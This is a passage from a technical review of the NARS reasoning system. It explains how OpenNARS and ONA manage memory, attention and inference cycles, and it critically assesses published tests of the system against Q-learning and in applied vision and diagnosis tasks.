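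In 1994 Wang replied to the charge of arbitrariness by pointing out that different routes through the rules lead to the same frequency. Instead of using induction, a system can convert "robins are birds" into "birds are robins" and then deduce that birds fly. With the numbers used above, this route gives a frequency of 1 and a confidence of 0.43, compared with 0.45 from induction. He concluded that the functions were not "coined individually in ad hoc ways", because they all rest on the same interpretation of truth values.

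This is evidence that the functions fit together, but other sets might too. The current deduction function has also weakened the agreement. If robins did not fly, induction would provide negative evidence about birds, while the route through conversion would provide none.

Some of the functions follow directly from the definition of evidence. Revision adds up evidence, and negation swaps the amounts of positive and negative evidence. The functions for goals follow from it least directly, and *Anti-Goal Reasoning* concedes that they "may not have been well justified".

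In deduction, the premises alone don't determine the conclusion's truth value. If 90 percent of the people in a town are commuters and 90 percent of commuters nationwide drive, the share of townspeople who drive could be anything from 0 to 100 percent, because the town's commuters might all take the train. Any formula that gives a single number must assume something about how the groups overlap. PLN's assumption is explicit, and applying it requires term probabilities. Wang makes his assumption in the third step of his procedure, where he multiplies the premises' values as if they were independent. Goertzel calls his own independence assumption crude and suspects that NARS may rely on something similar.

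## Memory, attention and the working cycle in OpenNARS and ONA

The rules of Non-Axiomatic Logic determine what follows from two premises, but the system has to choose the premises. With 10,000 beliefs, it has about 50 million pairs to choose from. According to *The Conceptual Design of OpenNARS 3.1.0* (Wang, Hammer and colleagues, 2020), an inference step takes on the order of a millisecond. At that rate, trying every pair once would take about 14 hours. Each new conclusion would add another 10,000 pairs, and new questions would keep arriving.

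The Temple University notes *Memory and Control* describe extreme cases in which the choice is easy. A system with enough time can try everything, and a system that knows which step to take next can go straight to the answer. If a system has no idea which steps are promising, every strategy is equally good. Real systems have some idea of which steps are promising, but it is often wrong.

NARS deals with this by working on many tasks at once, at different speeds, and shifting its effort as it learns more. In his thesis, Wang calls this controlled concurrency.

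### Concepts

Requiring premises to share a term already rules out most pairs. Suppose the 10,000 beliefs use 1,000 different terms, and each term occurs in 20 beliefs. Each term then connects 190 pairs of beliefs, for a total of 190,000 pairs. Processing them takes about three minutes instead of 14 hours.

NARS organizes its memory into concepts, each named by a term. In the simplest version, the concept "bird" holds every task and belief that contains the term "bird". In an example from *A General Theory of Intelligence*, the system combines "robins are birds" and "birds are animals" in this concept to derive "robins are animals". It then sends the conclusion to the concepts "robin" and "animal", where it can be combined with other beliefs.

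OpenNARS, the Java implementation, is more complicated because a statement can itself be a term. "Robins are birds" has its own concept, with a table of the system's beliefs about that statement, and the concepts "robin" and "bird" link to it. The table can hold several versions of a belief that rest on different evidence. Every concept in which the system can process a task also links to that task, and each link has its own priority. A question about whether penguins swim might have a good chance of being processed in the concept "penguin" but little chance in "swimmer", where more tasks compete.

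### Priority and forgetting

Every concept, task and link has a budget, which consists of three numbers between 0 and 1:

- priority, which determines how likely the item is to get the next step of processing;
- durability, which determines how slowly the priority falls;
- quality, which reflects the item's long-term value and keeps its priority from falling to zero.

Wang's original design had only priority and durability. Hammer, Lofthouse and Wang (2016), in *The OpenNARS Implementation of the Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System*, added quality.

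An item's priority is multiplied by its durability after each fixed period. If a task has a durability of 0.5, a starting priority of 0.8 falls to 0.4, then 0.2, then 0.1. With a durability of 0.9, it would still be 0.58 after three periods. Updating every item in every cycle would take too long, so OpenNARS approximates this decay by lowering an item's priority when it puts the item back after use.

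Priority can also rise. If a task arrives again while an earlier copy is still waiting, OpenNARS merges the two and combines their priorities with the "or" operator from the logic, so 0.5 and 0.6 become 0.8. A concept gains priority in the same way whenever it receives a new link. This resembles priming in psychology, where hearing the word "nurse" makes it easier to recognize "doctor". The extra attention may also revive an old question in the same concept, and Wang and his colleagues suggest this as an explanation of inspiration.

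OpenNARS keeps competing items in a bag, a data structure with a fixed capacity. The system draws items from a bag at random, with chances roughly proportional to their priorities, so it selects an item with a priority of 0.8 about four times as often as one with 0.2. An ordinary priority queue would always return the item with the highest priority. Wang and colleagues reject this because low-priority items might never be selected, and their low priority may be a mistake.

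When a bag is full, the system removes the item with the lowest priority to make room for a new one. NARS forgets in two ways. An item with low priority is hard to recall but can become active again, whereas a removed item is gone unless the system receives or derives it again. A removed item's effect on other beliefs can remain. If NARS has lowered its frequency for "birds fly" because of penguins, the frequency stays lower even after the system has forgotten the penguins.

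### One working cycle

NARS repeats the same short cycle for as long as it runs. In the version that *Memory and Control* describes, the system:

1. draws a concept from memory;
2. draws a task from that concept;
3. draws a belief from the same concept;
4. applies the inference rules that fit this task and belief, which produces new tasks;
5. puts the used items back with adjusted priorities;
6. sends the new tasks, and any input that has arrived, to the concepts where they belong, and reports an answer if it is the best so far.

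Each cycle takes a small and roughly constant amount of time, so new input never has to wait for a long computation to finish.

In OpenNARS, a new task's priority is the product of the priorities of the task and belief it came from, adjusted for the type of inference. If these are 0.8 and 0.5, the new task starts at 0.4 or less. Long chains of reasoning therefore gradually receive less attention. If a belief leads to a high-priority task or helps to answer a question, the link to that belief gains quality and stays active longer, so the system learns from experience which beliefs are worth consulting.

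### From a first answer to a better one

Suppose someone asks NARS whether whales are warm-blooded. The system has four relevant beliefs, each with a frequency of 1 and a confidence of 0.9: whales are animals, warm-blooded things are animals, whales are mammals, and mammals are warm-blooded. The table shows one way the process could go. The system spends the cycles missing from the table on other tasks.

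| Cycle | What the system combines | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The question and "whales are animals" | New question: are warm-blooded things animals? |
| 3 | The new question and a stored belief | Yes, and this belief gains priority |
| 4 | "Warm-blooded things are animals" and "whales are animals" | Whales are warm-blooded (confidence 0.45) |
| 11 | The original question and "whales are mammals" | New question: are mammals warm-blooded? |
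| 15 | The new question and a stored belief | Yes, and this belief gains priority |
| 16 | "Mammals are warm-blooded" and "whales are mammals" | Whales are warm-blooded (confidence 0.81) |
| 17 | The two answers | Whales are warm-blooded (confidence 0.84) |

The answer in cycle 4 comes from abduction and is little more than a guess, since by the same reasoning trout would be warm-blooded. But it is available early, and the user can tell from its low confidence not to rely on it. The answer in cycle 16 comes from deduction. The two answers are based on different inputs, so the revision rule can combine them in cycle 17.

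After its first answer, the system keeps working on the question but spends less time on it. OpenNARS records how far it has achieved each task. For a yes-or-no question, this achievement level is the confidence of the best answer so far, and the system multiplies the question's priority by 1 minus that level. If the priority starts at 0.8, it falls to about 0.44 after the first answer and 0.08 after the second, even without ordinary decay.

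If the system had happened to draw "whales are mammals" in cycle 1, it could have found the better answer by cycle 4. If more urgent tasks had arrived in cycle 5, it might never have improved on the guess. The system stops processing a question when other tasks take up its time, regardless of what answer it has found by then.

### Why there is no fixed running time

Computer scientists can usually say how an algorithm's running time grows with the size of the problem. A good sorting program, for example, needs a little more than twice as long to sort twice as many names. No such formula exists for the question about whales, because the number of cycles it takes depends on what else is in memory, which tasks are competing, and what the system has recently processed.

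Each cycle follows an algorithm, but no algorithm determines how the cycles combine into a solution, so Wang calls this case-by-case problem solving. Just asking a question changes the priorities that determine how the system handles it the next time it is asked.

*Memory and Control* says that this approach gains flexibility and creativity but "lacks predictability and repeatability". OpenNARS is unpredictable only in practice. Wang and colleagues prefer to run it as a single sequence of steps, so that a developer who restores the initial memory and replays the complete input gets exactly the same behavior. Without this repeatability, errors in the program would be very hard to find.

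Users also have to decide how many cycles to run. Gabriel and Wang (2026), in *From Natural Language to Executable Narsese*, run ONA for 20 cycles before asking a question and count a missing answer as "uncertain". This is a reasonable convention, but "uncertain" can then mean either that the premises don't determine the answer or that the system needed more cycles.

### The architecture of OpenNARS

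Before version 3.1.0, OpenNARS had a memory, an inference engine and a single buffer for new tasks. The inference engine receives one task and one belief, applies the rules that fit them, and returns the results. It stores nothing, and each pair can trigger only a limited number of rules.

The 2020 design leaves the memory and engine mostly unchanged but replaces the single buffer with several channels and buffers. Each channel handles one kind of input and output, such as typed Narsese, a database or a camera. The system's own conclusions go into a buffer for internal experience. The channels and this buffer feed an overall buffer, which passes selected tasks to memory.

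The buffers also make the first connections between events in time in OpenNARS. In memory, two premises must share a term to be combined, but "there is lightning" and "there is thunder" share none. A buffer can combine them because one closely follows the other. It holds tasks only briefly, by default for the present moment and the one before, which keeps the number of combinations small. The overall buffer needs a longer window because patterns involving several senses tend to take more time.

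Once OpenNARS has formed the belief that thunder follows lightning, it expects thunder after the next flash. If none comes, the system counts this as negative evidence. Only beliefs formed directly from a sequence of events create such expectations. Other predictions may concern something the system cannot observe, so not observing it would not be evidence against them.

Operations also go through channels. NARS might send a command to a robot's arm and receive the result as new input. The system can learn what its self-monitoring operations do the same way it learns what moving an arm does. Wang and his colleagues think it may have to try some of these operations at random first, which they admit is risky.

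### What ONA changed

*OpenNARS for Applications*, by Hammer and Lofthouse, presents ONA as a practical alternative for uses that need proven techniques to work reliably. Years of small changes had made the OpenNARS code hard to maintain, and its control mechanism was complicated to tune. ONA combines the logic of OpenNARS with Lofthouse's event-driven control model and with methods for handling sensors and actions from an earlier program, which Hammer had presented in *Adaptive Neuro-Symbolic Network Agent* (2019). Hammer and Lofthouse wrote ONA in C so that it would run on many kinds of hardware, including small embedded devices.

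| | OpenNARS 3.1.0 | ONA |
|---|---|---|
| What starts an inference step | A concept drawn from a bag | The highest-priority events in a queue |
| How the system selects items | At random, weighted by priority | By rank |
| What it removes from a full memory | The concept with the lowest priority | The least useful concept |
| What it stores about a statement | Several beliefs with different evidence | One lasting belief, the latest event and a predicted event |
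| Reasoning about time and action | Uses the general inference engine, with help from the buffers | Has its own inference process |

ONA takes the highest-priority events from its queue and combines each with beliefs from the most active related concepts. It then returns the events to the queue with lower priority. Every event also loses priority while it waits, so old events cannot stay at the top of the queue forever.

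A new conclusion's priority is the product of four numbers: the priority of the event, the priority of the concept that supplied the belief, the expectation of the conclusion, and

1 / log₂(1 + c)

where c is the number of parts in the conclusion. "Robins are animals" has three parts, including the copula, so the last factor is 0.5. If the event has a priority of 1, the concept 0.8 and the conclusion an expectation of 0.9, the new priority is 0.36. A conclusion with fifteen parts would get only half as much. This discourages ONA from pursuing ever longer combinations of terms.

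When memory is full, ONA removes concepts according to how often and how recently it has used them. It scores each concept by dividing its number of uses by one more than the number of time steps since its last use. A concept used once, in the current step, scores 1, the same as a concept used a hundred times, most recently 99 steps ago. If the system uses neither for another thousand steps, the older concept scores about 0.09 and the newer one about 0.001. New concepts can therefore stay in memory at first, but established ones survive longer without use.

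**Events and lasting beliefs.** ONA stores events, such as "the door is open now", separately from lasting beliefs, such as "the door is usually closed". When it reasons about the present, it uses what it has recently observed or predicted about the door. If it has no such information, it uses the lasting belief.

**Rules about actions.** ONA learns rules of the form

(condition, action) ⇒ result

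In one of Brady's sample programs, the input twice describes an agent seeing food, grabbing, and then having food. When the agent next sees food and its goal is to have some, it grabs, although nobody has given it a rule for this.

Hammer (2022), in *Reasoning-Learning Systems Based on Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System Theory*, explains how ONA learns which actions lead to which results. ONA keeps a short window of recent events. If the window contains the condition, the action and the result in the right order, the induction rule creates a belief that connects them, or adds evidence to an existing one. The evidence counts for less if more time passes between the events. ONA stores only a limited number of these beliefs for each result and drops those with the lowest expectation. Before it has any, it tries actions at random.

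Failures are harder to learn from because the system has to decide how long to wait for the result. ONA avoids this decision by adding a little negative evidence as soon as it expects a result. If the result comes, ONA adds a larger amount of positive evidence.

This is simple and needs no deadline, but it distorts the frequency. Suppose ONA adds 0.1 units of negative evidence at each attempt and 0.8 units of positive evidence at each success. A rule that always works has a frequency of 0.89, and a rule that works half the time has a frequency of 0.8. The better rule still has the higher frequency, but neither frequency matches the rule's actual success rate.

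### What ONA gave up

ONA is more focused because it chooses the highest-ranked items, but it loses the bag's advantage of occasionally selecting unpromising ones. ONA also keeps only one lasting belief about each statement. In the earlier example of the two valve inspectors, it could store the combined result but not the original reports, so it couldn't later discover that they conflict.

The separate process for time and action departs further from Wang's plan, in which one reasoning mechanism handles perception, planning and everything else. Hammer and Lofthouse argue that separating the two processes avoids the complexity of treating them together. The processes cover the first eight layers of the logic but not the ninth, self-monitoring.

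Hammer notes that ONA has since replaced its original event window with a method that can also learn from derived events. According to the release notes from OpenNARS, the project that publishes ONA, version 0.9.0 was the first to support the first six layers almost completely, but reasoning about general knowledge could then interfere with learning and acting. Version 0.9.3, from April 2025, solves this with two restrictions. ONA now forms compound terms more selectively, and when it uses general knowledge to reason about an event, it combines the event only with lasting beliefs. The developers intend to lift these restrictions once they find an equally effective solution.

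### Newer tools and the state of the code

Brady's DriftScript, the keyword-based alternative to Narsese, is one of several recent tools that build on ONA. It comes with DriftNARS, a modified copy of ONA that programmers can embed in other software. Using DriftScript doesn't change the reasoning. Brady ran twelve programs in both languages and got identical output. DriftNARS can call outside programs over the web, so an operation such as "press" can control a real device. ONA's release notes describe a similar connection to OpenCog Hyperon, another AGI project, and unfinished work on a link to the robot software ROS 2.

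Version 0.9.3 was still ONA's latest release in December 2025. Researchers continue to use the program, as Gabriel and Wang did for their 2026 paper, and DriftNARS reuses part of its code. ONA therefore still works, but it is unclear whether anyone regularly maintains the original.

The state of OpenNARS is less clear. In January 2025, Wang described it as under development and said that work was focused on the control mechanism and the input and output channels. The 2020 design had the same focus, which suggests slow progress. His description doesn't establish how actively anyone was maintaining the code in 2026.

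### Is control the unsolved part?

Someone who fully accepts the logic could still doubt that NARS can work on a large scale. The system might have all the beliefs it needs to answer a question but never combine the right two in an inference, and this seems more likely as the number of beliefs grows.

As memory grows, a bag takes longer to return a particular concept, even one with high priority. Suppose one concept is needed to answer a question and has a priority of 0.9, while all the others have 0.1. With 100 concepts in memory, a bag returns the needed one about once every 12 draws. With 10,000 concepts, it takes about 1,100 draws. The system must then also draw the right task and belief from that concept, and a difficult question may need several such steps in a row. Forgetting limits the size of memory, but it may remove something the system will need.

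Wang and colleagues describe the logic as relatively stable and the control mechanism as still under study. *Memory and Control* calls the control part "less mature" and explains that it had to come later because it depends on the logic. Brady warns that his program for fetching a key and unlocking a door may fail with too few cycles or the wrong priorities, and that longer plans are not guaranteed to work.

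The priorities in a real system would not stay at 0.1 and 0.9, because a question activates the concepts it mentions and useful links gain quality. This should help with familiar kinds of question, where the system has learned which beliefs to consult. It helps less when the essential belief has never been useful before, as often happens with new problems. OpenNARS also avoids many useless combinations by forming a new compound term only if experience provides some evidence for it.

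Wang and his colleagues add that no control strategy can be best in every possible future, so they aim for a reasonable one that achieves all the system's tasks as far as possible, with more weight on the urgent ones. This is a fair reply to a demand for a perfect strategy, but the skeptic asks only for one that still works when memory is large.

ONA offers the best evidence that better control is possible. On a problem about improvising a screwdriver, it needed at most 30 steps, while OpenNARS often needed 100,000 or more. But Hammer and Lofthouse changed many things at once, so the comparison doesn't show which change reduced the number of steps. One small problem is also weak evidence about performance with a large memory. A more direct test would be to add thousands of unrelated beliefs and measure how many more cycles the system needs to answer the same questions.

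The restrictions in version 0.9.3 strengthen the skeptic's case. They limited general reasoning to keep it from interfering with action. This is sensible for a robot with a limited set of tasks, but a general-purpose system may need the conclusions that ONA no longer draws.

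## What the programs have been shown to do

Researchers have tried OpenNARS and ONA on simple games, camera images, simulated traffic, faulty devices and logic problems. Most of the tests are small. In several of them, NARS is one part of a larger system, so a good result is not always due to NARS.

### Learning to act

ONA learns by trial and error which actions lead to its goals. The standard approach to such problems is reinforcement learning, in which a program learns to collect as much reward as it can. Researchers have mostly compared ONA with Q-learning, a basic method from 1989.

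Q-learning keeps a table of estimates of how much reward will follow each action in each situation, with later rewards counting for less. After every step, it moves the estimate for the action it just took toward the sum of the reward it received and the highest estimate for the new situation.

*Comparing NARS and Reinforcement Learning* (Beikmohammadi and Magnusson, 2023) tested a NARS program and a reinforcement learning program on seven tasks from OpenAI Gym, a public collection of test environments. Each program ran ten times on each task, for 100,000 steps per run.

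| Task | What the program has to do | Rewards for Q-learning | Better program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cliff Walking | Cross a grid beside a cliff | −1 per step, −100 for stepping off the cliff | Q-learning |
| Taxi | Pick up a passenger and deliver them | −1 per step, −10 for an illegal pickup or drop-off, +20 for a delivery | Q-learning |
| Flappy Bird | Steer a bird through gaps between pipes | +1 per step survived | Q-learning |
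| Frozen Lake (four versions) | Cross the ice without falling into a hole | +1 for reaching the goal, otherwise 0 | ONA |

The lake has 16 or 64 squares, and each size comes in a normal and a slippery version. On slippery ice, a move goes in the intended direction a third of the time and sideways otherwise.

Beikmohammadi and Magnusson conclude that ONA and Q-learning perform comparably on average and that NARS could be a viable substitute for reinforcement learning, particularly when actions have uncertain results. But ONA's four wins were all on versions of one game, and Q-learning won the other three games.

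The difference in rewards may explain this pattern. Q-learning received every reward in the table, while ONA received a signal only when it completed the task. On Frozen Lake, the two are equivalent. On Cliff Walking, Q-learning lost 100 points for each fall, whereas ONA received no signal that falling was bad. Narsese can express a goal of staying off the cliff, and adding one might have narrowed the gap.

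Q-learning did better than ONA at Flappy Bird, despite receiving less information. ONA received the distance to the next pipe and the bird's height relative to the gap as two separate numbers. Q-learning received only the sum of their sizes, according to Beikmohammadi (2022), in *NARS vs. Reinforcement learning*, an earlier version of the study, so it could not tell a bird just above the gap from one just below it. However, the game has no natural finish, so it is unclear how often ONA received any signal of success.

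Q-learning has five settings in these experiments. One, the learning rate, controls how much each new experience changes an estimate. Another controls how much distant rewards count, and the other three control how often the program tries a random action. Beikmohammadi and Magnusson searched for the combination that worked best on average and used it for every task. For ONA, which needed no such search, they kept the default rate of random actions and specified only which actions each game allows.

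A single combination of settings cannot suit every game. In the 2022 version, which had one run per task and the same winners, Beikmohammadi set the learning rate to 0.7. Each new experience makes up 70 percent of the new estimate, and after three more tries of the same action in the same place, everything earlier counts for less than 3 percent. That does no harm if an action always has the same result, but on slippery ice it makes Q-learning's estimates depend mostly on the latest results. ONA adds up all its evidence, which suits this problem well, but a Q-learner with a lower learning rate would also average over many attempts.

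The exploration settings are also a problem. With the 2022 values, Q-learning's chance of taking a random action falls from 100 percent to about 6 percent over the first 300 attempts, whether or not it has found the goal. ONA explores less only when its predictions succeed. Beikmohammadi and Magnusson acknowledge that different settings might have helped Q-learning, but they regard ONA's smaller need for tuning as an advantage in itself.

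For someone who wants to use the program, it is. But ONA also has settings, such as how fast confidence fades and how desirable an action must be before ONA takes it. Its developers chose the defaults beforehand, and the comparison does not count that work.

Beikmohammadi and Magnusson did not build ONA, so their study is more independent than most. However, they thank Patrick Hammer, ONA's main developer, for advice and proofreading, and he co-edited the conference volume in which they published their results.

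### ONA's developer runs his own comparison

Hammer had already compared ONA with Q-learning on three simpler problems. In Space Invaders, the program moves sideways and shoots at an alien, and in Pong it moves a bat to hit a ball. In the third problem, it controls a robot that looks for food in a grid with walls. Hammer ran each program ten times on each problem, with 10,000 steps per run.

| Problem | Measure | ONA | Q-learning |
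|---|---|---|---|
| Space Invaders | Share of shots that hit | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| Pong | Share of balls hit | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Pong without a "stop" command | Share of balls hit | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Grid robot | Pieces of food collected | 91 | 87 |

Only the first version of Pong shows a large difference between ONA and the Q-learner. In this version, the bat keeps moving after a "left" or "right" command until the program sends a stop command. Q-learning assumes the Markov property, which means that the current situation and action are enough to predict what happens next. That assumption fails here because the result of doing nothing depends on whether the bat is already moving. ONA learned to use the stop command in seven of its ten runs, and the Q-learner never did. When Hammer removed the command, the difference almost disappeared.

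Hammer concludes that ONA performs better when the Markov property fails. This would be useful for a system that may not have a complete description of its situation. But the usual remedy in reinforcement learning is to add the missing fact to the description, which here is the bat's direction. Hammer gave both programs the same incomplete input, which is fair to both but tests Q-learning without that remedy. One game is also not much evidence for a general conclusion.

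The grid robot's result is uncertain because Hammer writes that Q-learning finished slightly ahead, but his table shows ONA ahead. The final scores may also understate what the Q-learner had learned, because it chose a random action 20 or 30 percent of the time, depending on the problem. ONA began at the same rate, but it tries fewer random actions as it becomes more confident about how to reach a goal.

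These problems are tiny. In Space Invaders, the programs receive one of three inputs, for an alien to the left, to the right or straight ahead. A person has already reduced the picture on the screen to these three cases. The results show that a system built for reasoning can also learn simple reactions about as well as a method designed for that purpose, but not how it would perform on a problem with thousands of relevant inputs.

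### When the controls reverse

A better test of adaptation is to change the task after the program has learned it. Eberding, Thórisson and colleagues (2021), in *Comparison of Machine Learners on an ABA Experiment Format*, did this with the cart-pole task, in which a program balances a pole on a cart by pushing the cart left or right. Thórisson's group develops a different AGI system, so it had no stake in ONA's success. However, Cisco, which was using NARS in its own projects, paid for part of the work.

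The group tested ONA, Q-learning and three reinforcement learners that use newer methods. A program passed when it kept the pole up for an average of 195 steps, or about four seconds, over 100 consecutive attempts. The researchers then swapped the controls, so that the command to push left pushed right. Once the program had passed again, they swapped the controls back.

Every program did much worse right after the first swap. Eberding and colleagues report that only ONA performed about as well after the second swap as it had at the beginning, which they take as evidence that it had retained what it learned before. This may be because ONA's logic keeps old evidence even when new evidence contradicts it, so the experience from the first phase could count again in the third.

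In the same paper, two of the rival programs, Q-learning and a related method based on neural networks, passed faster after each swap than in the phase before. Which program adapted best therefore depends on whether we judge by performance after a change or by speed of recovery.

The comparison also has weaknesses that favor ONA:

- *Runs.* ONA had only five runs, while most of the others had 30. The paper justifies this by calling ONA's behavior deterministic, but it also says that ONA starts with partly random exploration.
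- *Actions.* ONA could choose not to push at all, and the other programs could not.
- *Input.* ONA and the Q-learner cannot process continuous measurements, so the researchers divided each measurement into ranges. ONA's ranges were narrow around the balance point, where small differences matter most. The Q-learner's ranges for the speed of the cart were nearly 7 meters per second wide, which told it little more than the direction.

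Eberding and colleagues note that such ranges bring the designers' knowledge into the Q-learner. ONA's ranges also do this, and they look better suited to the task. Repeating the experiment with the same inputs and actions for both systems would show how much of ONA's result depends on these choices.

### Streets, shelves and a driver's warning

NARS takes sentences as input. When researchers use it with a camera, other software has to turn the image into statements such as "object 12 is a car", and NARS reasons about those.

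*A Reasoning Based Model for Anomaly Detection in the Smart City Domain* (Hammer, Lofthouse and colleagues, 2021) describes a project with Cisco that applied OpenNARS to street scenes. A proprietary tracker followed the objects in view and supplied their types. OpenNARS started with a small set of general concepts and learned to classify regions of the scene by the objects that usually appeared in them. For instance, a region where the tracker keeps reporting cars is probably a road, and a pedestrian who stays there might be an anomaly worth reporting.

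The logic suits this task because nobody has to label the road in advance, each new object adds a little evidence, and the system can revise its conclusion if the city closes the road to traffic. Hammer and colleagues present the work as a demonstration of how to predict and detect several kinds of anomaly. To judge it as a monitoring system, we would also need to know how many anomalies it misses, how many false alarms it raises, and whether a simple count of objects in each region would work as well.

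A later project with Cisco combined NARS with other software. *A Metamodel and Framework for Artificial General Intelligence From Theory to Practice* (Latapie, Kilic and colleagues, 2021) describes the framework and a test on shop shelves. Wang and Thórisson are among the paper's ten authors. In the test, the system had to classify parts of a camera image as shelves, products or something else.

This test used conventional image-processing programs rather than a neural network. They grouped pixels by color, found straight lines and turned the image into rectangles. Another program described how the rectangles were arranged, for example that one was above or inside another. NARS then classified the rectangles using four rules that people had written. One rule is that a rectangle aligned with a shelf can be a shelf too.

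The main example had 152 rectangles, which produced 1,478 lines of Narsese. When NARS received all the lines at once, its average accuracy was 46 percent. Since 107 of the rectangles were products, a program that answered "product" every time would have scored 70 percent.

Latapie and colleagues then added a step they call focus of attention, which divided the scene into overlapping regions and gave NARS one region at a time. If NARS classified the same rectangle differently in two regions, the framework kept the answer with the higher frequency and confidence. Accuracy rose to 95 percent, or about 144 of the 152 rectangles. The system worked with several camera angles and arrangements of products without retraining.

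The improvement shows that the four rules and the logic were good enough for the task. It also shows that NARS could not choose well among fewer than 1,500 statements by itself, although its control mechanism is mainly meant to decide what to attend to. The surrounding framework had to make that choice. This is one of the most relevant results in the literature for skeptics who think control is the unsolved part of NARS.

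The paper claims a dramatic improvement over the best AI systems available, but its results for the shelves only compare the framework with and without the attention step. A neural network trained to recognize products was an obvious system to compare it with. The network would have needed labeled pictures, which the framework did not, and the comparison could have shown how many it needs to reach 95 percent.

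**Driving.** *Neurosymbolic hybrid approach to driver collision warning* (Yun, Lu and colleagues, 2022) describes a system, based mostly on neural networks, for warning the drivers of police cars and ambulances about possible collisions. A team from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory and Temple University, including Hammer and Wang, built the system and tested it in CARLA, a driving simulator.

A neural network called YOLOv4 found vehicles, pedestrians and traffic lights in the camera image, and other software tracked them and measured their distance with simulated radar. NARS received the type, location, speed and direction of each vehicle. It combined this information with rules such as "if a car is approaching from the side and I raise an alert, there will be no crash". Its goal was to avoid a crash, so when a car approached, it raised the alert.

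Most of the measurements in the paper concern the neural network. Retraining it on images from the simulator increased its vehicle detection range from 60 to 88 meters. It also raised a measure of how well the boxes it drew around objects matched those objects, from 0.31 to 0.65. Both improvements would be the same if a different program issued the warnings.

The main result involving NARS is one warning, which the system gave 2.7 seconds before a crash, when a car weaved from behind toward an emergency vehicle parked on the shoulder of a freeway. Yun and colleagues do not report how often the system's warnings were correct, late or unnecessary. A programmer could also write the rule about approaching cars as a single "if ... then" instruction. NARS would be worth the extra complexity if it learned better rules from near misses or combined rules in ways nobody had planned. Yun and colleagues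 describe it as able to learn from its successes and failures, but they do not measure any such learning.

### Conditioning and fault diagnosis

The psychologist Robert Johansson runs psychological experiments on ONA, an approach he calls machine psychology. He takes the experiments from research on operant conditioning, in which an animal learns from the consequences of its actions.

Three of his tasks form a series. In the simplest, ONA has to learn which of two stimuli to choose. In another, the correct choice changes partway through, as in the cart-pole experiment. In the most difficult, the correct choice depends on a third stimulus. For example, ONA might have to choose the left stimulus after a circle appears and the right one after a square appears. ONA learned the tasks and changed its choices when the correct answer changed.

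An advantage of this approach is that psychologists designed the tasks for animals long ago, so Johansson did not invent them to suit ONA, and other researchers can give the same tasks to other programs. The tasks do suit ONA, however, because psychologists analyze operant behavior as a situation, an action and a consequence, and ONA stores what it learns about actions in almost the same form. Success therefore shows that ONA's learning mechanism works as its designers intended. It is weaker evidence that the mechanism explains how animals learn, or that it would still work with many more stimuli.

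In *Generalized Diagnostics with the Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System (NARS)*, Power, Li and Wang (2019) apply NARS to a more traditional problem for reasoning systems, finding the faulty part in a device. The usual approach describes the device in classical logic and searches for faults that would explain its behavior. Power and colleagues instead describe the device in Narsese and use NARS to search for the explanation.

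Suppose, for example, that NARS believes, with a confidence of 0.9 in each case, that a dead battery makes a flashlight dark and that a broken bulb does too. If it observes a dark flashlight, also with a confidence of 0.9, abduction supports each explanation with a confidence of 0.45. If the same battery then fails to power a radio, NARS has independent evidence that the battery is dead, and revision raises the confidence in that explanation to 0.62.

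A classical system with a complete description of the flashlight could list every possible combination of faults. Manufacturers often have such descriptions, and by Wang's standards NARS is then the wrong tool. NARS has a better chance with old or modified equipment, where the manual is wrong in places and the mechanic has to learn from earlier repairs. A convincing test would use such equipment and compare how many checks NARS and a conventional system need to find the fault.

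### Logic problems in English

In the newest test, Gabriel and Wang (2026) present 1,000 short reasoning problems in English, each with a version in predicate logic and a Narsese program that ONA can run. The problems come from ProverQA, an existing collection in which a language model writes the text and a theorem prover checks the logic. The answer to each is "true", "false" or "uncertain".

| Difficulty | Reasoning steps | Problems |
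|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1–2 | 400 |
| Medium | 3–5 | 300 |
| Hard | 6–9 | 300 |

In one problem, Jasiah values creativity and loves drawings, and anyone who does both is artistic. The question is whether Jasiah is not innovative. Nothing in the problem connects being artistic with being innovative, so the answer is "uncertain".

A conventional program translates the predicate logic into Narsese, and ONA runs the result. Gabriel and Wang count an answer as "true" if its frequency is at least 0.5 and as "false" if its frequency is at most 0.05. They count any other outcome as "uncertain", including when ONA gives no answer.

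The finished collection contains only problems that ONA answered correctly, so ONA's score on it is 100 percent by construction and doesn't measure how well ONA reasons. To judge that, we would need the number of discarded problems, which the paper does not report. ONA did very well if 1,000 problems were kept out of 1,100, but badly if they were kept out of 10,000. The breakdown by difficulty doesn't help either, because the hard problems that ONA could not solve were removed.

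The filter suits Gabriel and Wang's aim of testing whether a language model can translate English into Narsese. If ONA is known to give the right answer with a good translation, a wrong answer probably comes from a bad one. Any score on this test therefore measures the language model's translation rather than ONA's reasoning.

Even as a check on the Narsese programs, the filter has gaps. A program can give the right answer for the wrong reason:

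- The translation sometimes strengthens a premise. "Every guest drinks tea or coffee" becomes two statements, that every guest drinks tea and that every guest drinks coffee. The problem stays in the collection as long as the final answer happens to be correct.
- If the conclusion has several parts and the translator cannot turn all of it into a question, it asks about the first part only.
- A program that never answers anything would pass every problem whose correct answer is "uncertain".

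The scoring also fits poorly with Wang's logic. Suppose a problem states that artists are creative and that Mia is creative. NARS can conclude by abduction that Mia is an artist, with a frequency of 1 and a confidence of 0.45. The scoring ignores the low confidence and counts the answer as "true". The correct classical answer is "uncertain", so the filter removes the problem. The filter therefore tends to remove the problems that would show how NARS's reasoning differs from classical logic.

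Gabriel and Wang also trained a small language model, Microsoft's Phi-2, on the collection. The model reads the English text and picks one of the three answers, without using Narsese or ONA. They call its behavior in pilot experiments encouraging but give no accuracy figures. They hope to have a language model write the Narsese and ONA do the reasoning, but they have not yet achieved this.

### Do benchmarks count for or against NARS?

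The tests support the modest conclusion that the same logic can learn simple actions, classify regions of a street, sort rectangles and choose among explanations. ONA also learned several games with its default settings. Few programs have been used for such different purposes without new learning algorithms.

These tests do not demonstrate broad competence. For each problem, a person decided which statements NARS would receive, and in Space Invaders and the shop those decisions were a large part of the solution. The comparisons with Q-learning did not test whether learning one game helped or harmed ONA in the next, because ONA learned each game separately. NARS developers or their collaborators ran many of the tests. This is normal for a small project, but developers know which problems suit their program and how to phrase the input. Few of the studies use tasks on which other research groups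 regularly report scores, and the most common comparison is with Q-learning, a simple method from 1989.

Wang replies, as he does about IQ tests for computers, that scores on particular tasks measure skill and not intelligence. In the slides of his *AGI16 NARS Tutorial*, he contrasts mainstream AI, which treats intelligence as a collection of functions for specific problems, with AGI research, which treats it as one general-purpose capability.

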